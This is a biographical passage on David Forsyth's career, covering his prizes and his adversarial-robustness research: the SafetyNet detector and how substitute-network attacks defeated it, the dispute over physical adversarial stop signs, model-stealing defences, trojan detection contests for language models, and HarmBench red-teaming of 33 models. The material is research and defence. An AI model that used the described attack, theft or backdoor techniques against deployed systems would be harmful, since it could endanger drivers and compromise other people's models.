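
"Many of his former students are famous in their own right," according to a biography in the bookseller Abbey's listing for *Probability and Statistics for Computer Science*. That is a reasonable claim. Ramanan, who worked with Forsyth on tracking people, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2018, he and two co-authors won the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which honours CVPR papers that have proved influential over a decade, for a detector that represents an object as a set of movable parts. Forsyth's body plans used a similar idea.

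Tamara Berg became a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and later worked at Facebook. The Computer Vision Foundation lists her among the 2021 winners of the same prize, for *Baby Talk*, a program that composed simple descriptions of pictures. Ali Farhadi, the lead author of Forsyth's papers on attributes and picture descriptions, became a professor at the University of Washington and, in 2023, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Sergey Ioffe went to Google, where in 2015 he and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, a widely used method for training neural networks faster.

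### Prizes and fellowships

Forsyth's first major prize was the Marr Prize, for the best paper at ICCV in 1993. He shared it with Charlie Rothwell, Andrew Zisserman and Joseph Mundy for work on projective invariants. In 2002 his paper with Duygulu, Barnard and de Freitas on learning words from captioned pictures won the ECCV prize for the best paper in cognitive computer vision, which TTIC lists simply as a best paper award.

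The IEEE Computer Society gave him its 2005 Technical Achievement Award for "contributions to object recognition, tracking, and image-language analysis". In its citation, the society also credited this work with deepening understanding of how computer vision relates to other disciplines. One of his biographies dates the award to 2006, but the society's own date is more reliable.

He became a fellow of the IEEE, the engineering association to which the society belongs, in 2009. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, named him a fellow in 2013. TTIC and others give 2014 for the ACM fellowship, probably because the ACM announces its fellows late in the year and inducts them the following year.

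On 30 September 2024, at ECCV in Milan, Forsyth received the Mark Everingham Prize, which comes with $3,000 and a plaque. The prize rewards selfless contributions to the computer vision community and commemorates Everingham, who ran an influential series of object recognition contests. Most winners have built datasets or software, but Forsyth won for "continual advice and wisdom in overseeing the computer vision community's conferences and journals", according to TCPAMI's *For Contributions to the Computer Vision Community*.

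A year later he and Michal Irani, an Israeli vision researcher, each received the Distinguished Researcher Award, for research that has significantly advanced the field and influenced others. The TCPAMI committee's list of winners, *PAMI Distinguished Researcher Award*, gives no individual reasons.

Forsyth is the first person to win both the Distinguished Researcher Award and an unshared Everingham Prize. Wranovics wrote that he was the first to receive both awards, but two others had already done so if shared Everingham Prizes count. Szeliski shared one in 2015 for a set of image-matching tests and won the Distinguished Researcher Award in 2017. Pietro Perona had also won both by 2023, with his Everingham Prize shared among the 13 people behind a large image dataset.

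TCPAMI gives both awards, and Forsyth was a member of its awards committee in 2022, according to TCPAMI (2022). The committee manages the selection for the Everingham Prize and appoints a separate panel to judge the Distinguished Researcher Award. It is unclear whether he was still a member when he won. Such overlaps are common in the field, and six of the other seven members in 2022 have also won a TCPAMI career award.

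## How did he come to work on adversarial examples and AI safety?

Forsyth came to AI safety in two phases. In 2017 he and colleagues at Illinois began studying adversarial examples as a problem in object recognition, asking whether a program could detect them and whether they endangered self-driving cars. From 2022 he and Mantas Mazeika, a doctoral student he advised, co-wrote papers on model theft, trojans and red-teaming language models.

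### SafetyNet

An adversarial example exploits the calculation that neural networks use to learn. This calculation, the gradient, measures how the network's error would change if each of its internal numbers changed slightly. An attacker can make the same calculation for the pixels of an image, then nudge each pixel in the direction that increases the error. A change too small for a person to notice can make the network confidently give a wrong answer. The attacker may not need access to the network, because an image that fools one network often fools another trained for the same job.

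In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) added a second classifier to an ordinary one to catch adversarial images. They hypothesized that these images produce activity in the network's late layers that natural images don't. SafetyNet reads the unit outputs in one of those layers and rounds each to one of two or four levels, which turns the activity into a code. A support vector machine compares this code with stored codes from natural and adversarial images, and rejects the image if its code looks adversarial.

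The design keeps the attacker from getting a useful gradient. Each stored code influences the decision in proportion to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is its distance from the new code and σ is a width that the designer chooses. If the codes consist of zeros and ones, *d*² is the number of places where they differ. With σ = 1, a stored code that differs in four places has a weight of about 0.14. With σ = 0.5, the weight falls to about 0.0003. The detector's output is therefore almost flat except very close to a stored code, so an attacker who changes the image slightly learns almost nothing about which direction to change it in. Rounding the units' outputs also helps, because a small change in an output usually leaves its rounded value the same.

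SafetyNet also rejects images that the classifier labels with low confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, it rejected an image when the second most likely label was more than a quarter as probable as the first.

In the hardest tests, the attacker tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. Depending on the method, between 3% and 10% of the attack images got through on CIFAR-10, and between 2% and 23% on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. An earlier detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, tested with the same check for low-confidence answers, let through 1% to 35% on CIFAR-10 and 4% to 53% on ImageNet. The check also rejected 7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 11% of the ordinary ImageNet ones.

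The team had a practical use in mind called SceneProof, which was meant to let someone prove that a photograph showed a real scene by supplying a depth map captured at the same moment. It is hard to edit a depth map to match an altered photograph, so a classifier could check whether the two agreed. When the team attacked fake pairs to make them pass as real, an ordinary network accepted 33% of them and the strongest version of SafetyNet accepted 13%. That version still accepted 8% of fake pairs without any attack.

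Lu and colleagues also offered an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. A network divides the space of possible images into an enormous number of small cells, most of which contain no training example. In some of these empty cells, a unit in a late layer may produce a large output that training never corrected. Natural images rarely fall in such cells, so the network scores well on ordinary tests, but an attacker can find one by searching near almost any image. Lu and colleagues showed that a network could contain such cells, but not that they cause adversarial examples in real networks.

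Forsyth and his coauthors knew that hiding the gradient had failed to protect other networks, since attackers could use the gradient of a similar network instead. But they reported that hiding it was "highly effective for SafetyNet", because attacks built using other networks mostly failed, as did attacks on a smoothed version of the detector.

This confidence soon looked doubtful. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on attackers being unable to use their gradients directly. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. Where a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, they ran the step as normal but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation, which was often close enough for the attack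 to work.

That October, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) tested SafetyNet, which was not among the nine, in *Stochastic Substitute Training*. They trained stand-in networks to imitate the defended classifier and its detector, then used the stand-ins' gradients to attack it. The attacker could see the classifier's raw scores and the detector's output, but not the internals of either. The attack succeeded on 98 of 100 images.

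The SafetyNet code was not public, so Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt it, choosing the rounding levels themselves because the original paper didn't specify them. They tested it only on handwritten digits. With the defence in place, the attack had to change images more, by an average of 3.37 on their scale, against 1.57 when they used the same method on an undefended digit classifier. Still, the result undermines SafetyNet's central claim. Lu's team had tried attacks from networks trained separately, but attacks from a stand-in trained on the defended system's own answers were far more effective.

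### The dispute over stop signs

Unlike a classifier, a detector must find the objects in a scene and draw a box round each before labelling it. A self-driving car needs a detector because a stop sign fills only a small part of the camera's image. By 2017 researchers had shown that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier when photographed. The effect of such images on a detector in a moving car was unknown.

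Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested this in July. The team, which included Forsyth, photographed real stop signs from a car, altered the pictures by three standard methods and printed them on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from two distances and ran YOLO, a widely used detector, on the results. These are the figures for the alterations designed to fool YOLO itself:

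| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Share of normal rate | Detected at 1.5 m | Share of normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | – | 28% | – |
| Fast sign method | 57% | 88% | 29% | 104% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 45% | 27% | 96% |
| L-BFGS method | 34% | 52% | 33% | 118% |

The iterative method more than halved detection at 0.5 metres but had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. The team concluded that an adversarial pattern works only over a narrow range of distances, so an approaching car would recognise the sign correctly in most frames. A simple majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

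The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. Distance didn't always weaken an attack, either. Signs altered by the fast sign method to fool a classifier were detected at 70% of the normal rate from 0.5 metres but only 23% from 1.5 metres, probably because their coarser patterns showed up better from farther away. The team also admitted that their attack on YOLO wasted effort on outputs unrelated to stop signs.

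They then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one run, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise the results for altered and unaltered signs were similar. Lu and colleagues wrote that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances". But they left open whether someone could build an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, they thought adversarial examples might be just a curiosity.

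OpenAI replied on 17 July with *Robust adversarial inputs*, in which Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples were fragile. Enlarging his altered picture of a cat by just 0.2% restored the right label. He then searched for a change that would work on average over many random enlargements, rotations and shifts, and the classifier still labelled the resulting picture a desktop computer under all of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) extended the approach to solid objects. The two works answered the July question for classifiers, but neither fooled a detector.

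Meanwhile Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues had used posters and stickers to make physical stop signs that classifiers misread from many positions. Forsyth's team ran two detectors, YOLO and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN, on the videos of these signs. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reported that both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

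They blamed the way Evtimov's team had prepared the pictures. That team had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before giving it to the classifier. Forsyth and his co-authors argued that accurate cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which was the effect in dispute. A detector has to place its own boxes, and it does so imprecisely. Tests of detectors commonly accept a box if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half the area the two cover together. A box of the right size can be off by a third of its width and still pass. An adversarial pattern therefore has to work wherever it falls within the box, as well as at different distances, angles and light levels.

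Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical argument, related to the one about empty pockets. If adversarial examples occupy tiny regions scattered among ordinary images, a pattern that works over a continuous range of distances and angles would need those regions to join up in an orderly way. They couldn't see why a network's mistakes would be so well organised. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. They thought a pattern that worked occasionally, under the right viewing conditions, was more likely than one that always worked.

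Two months later, Forsyth's three co-authors produced adversarial examples that fooled a detector, in a paper that does not list him as an author. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) searched for a single pattern that would lower Faster R-CNN's score for a stop sign across frames from 12 videos. Tiny changes were enough to hide the sign in one picture, but the researchers had to alter it drastically to hide it across many views.

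Their physical results were mixed. They printed three patterns, stuck them to a real sign and filmed it while driving past. Two of the patterns worked only occasionally. The third was the most extreme, and a bright version of it worked well against a background of trees. Faster R-CNN found that sign in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign. Against the sky, it found the same altered sign in 22 of 24 close frames. It missed most of the ordinary signs filmed from farther away against the sky, so its failures on altered signs at that distance are weak evidence that the patterns worked. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would be, rarely worked.

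Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues did better in 2018 with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapting their earlier method by simulating changes in a sign's size, position and perspective. In a laboratory video, YOLO missed the sign in about 85% of frames with either a full poster or just stickers. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, which they had not designed it for, in 85.9% of laboratory frames and 40.2% of outdoor ones.

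Forsyth's distinction between classifiers and detectors still held. Eykholt and colleagues agreed that detectors were harder to attack, and their original method needed substantial changes before it would work on a detector. In December, Lu and colleagues went further, suggesting that a detector's search for boxes acts as a natural defence. The physical signs in both papers were also visibly altered, although stickers can pass for graffiti.

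The reassuring conclusion from July no longer held. A majority vote over all the outdoor frames would have missed the sign with YOLO, though not with Faster R-CNN. Eykholt's team left tests on moving vehicles for later, but there was now little reason to expect changes of distance and angle alone to protect a car. Lu and colleagues guessed that tiny alterations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which a change of view easily disrupts, while large ones work as patterns that the network recognises. That would explain why only conspicuous alterations kept working during the drive past the sign.

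### Working with Mazeika

Bo Li, one of the researchers behind the stickered stop signs, later joined Illinois and became a co-author of Forsyth's. Forsyth chaired Mazeika's doctoral committee, which included Li and the AI safety researcher David Krueger. Mazeika's dissertation dealt directly with AI safety, including trojans, red-teaming and model stealing.

Model stealing means copying a model by sending it many queries and training a new model on the answers. This saves the thief from having to collect and label data. The thief can also use the copy to plan adversarial attacks on the original, much as the imitation networks were used against SafetyNet. Companies can make theft harder by giving out less information, but this also hurts honest users and outside researchers who want to examine the model. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) reports that OpenAI's service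 returned only 2% of the probabilities its model computed, and AI21 Studio's returned 0.03%.

The three proposed returning all the probabilities, but altering them slightly to disrupt the training of a copy. Suppose a model gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", and the defender allows a total change of 0.2. The program calculates how far extra probability on each label would push the copy's training in a harmful direction. If "fox" scores highest and "cat" lowest, it moves 0.1 from "cat" to "fox". The user receives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and "cat" is still the top answer.

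Mazeika and colleagues proved that taking probability from the lowest-scoring labels and giving it to the highest-scoring one is the best possible choice within the limit. They also found a way to calculate the scores with about as much computation as three extra runs of the network, while the direct method needs one run for every label. The proof assumes that the defender can see inside the thief's model. In practice the defender can't, so the program uses a substitute network and relies on the effect carrying over to the thief's. In most of their tests, it made copies less accurate than the best earlier defences did. It could also plant a watermark, a hidden response that would later identify a stolen copy.

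Forsyth and Mazeika's next project, *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), tested whether a program could predict people's emotions and wellbeing from what they see, which would matter for any AI system meant to act on human preferences. The researchers collected ratings for more than 60,000 videos. In one task, online workers compared 15 pairs of videos and judged which of each pair other workers would find more pleasant. They could mark a preference as strong or slight, and could decline to answer only once. Video models built mainly to recognise actions learned to predict such judgements fairly well, though with room for improvement.

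Mazeika also led the Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023, with Forsyth among the organisers. A trojan is hard to find by ordinary testing because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. In the first contest, which was about image classifiers, entrants had to tell networks with trojans from clean ones, work out what the trojans did, or build trojans that would escape detection.

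The 2023 contest moved to language models. The organisers gave entrants the harmful outputs and asked them to recover the hidden triggers. Finding some text that forced a model to produce an output was much easier than finding the trigger the organisers had planted. In a 2024 analysis of the contest, Narek Maloyan and colleagues reported that the best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers, roughly what random guessing with similar sentences would achieve.

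Other work that year was more encouraging about catching a trojan in action. Researchers at Anthropic had trained language models with trojans that survived standard safety training. In a follow-up, they found that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from a model's internal activity when the model would misbehave. SafetyNet had relied on a similar idea. However, the Anthropic team warned that trojans planted on purpose might be easier to detect than ones that arose naturally.

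The 2023 contest had a second track on red-teaming. HarmBench, published the following year, dealt with the same subject on a larger scale, and ML Anthology lists Forsyth as a co-author. Before HarmBench, researchers tested their attacks on different sets of harmful requests and judged success in different ways, so nobody could say which attack or defence was best. Even the maximum length they set for a model's answers could change the measured success rate by up to 30 percentage points.

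HarmBench provided 510 harmful behaviours and a standard way to judge whether a model had carried them out. The team used it to compare 18 methods of attack on 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones in the same family. The team also trained a model against a constantly updated set of attacks, which made it much more resistant to the kind of attack used in training.

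Others soon adopted the test. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco tried 50 HarmBench prompts on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported that it blocked none of them.

HarmBench's other authors include Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who has warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Co-writing the paper doesn't show that Forsyth shares this view. His 2025 papers include work on privacy and on data attribution, which traces a model's output to the training examples that influenced it.
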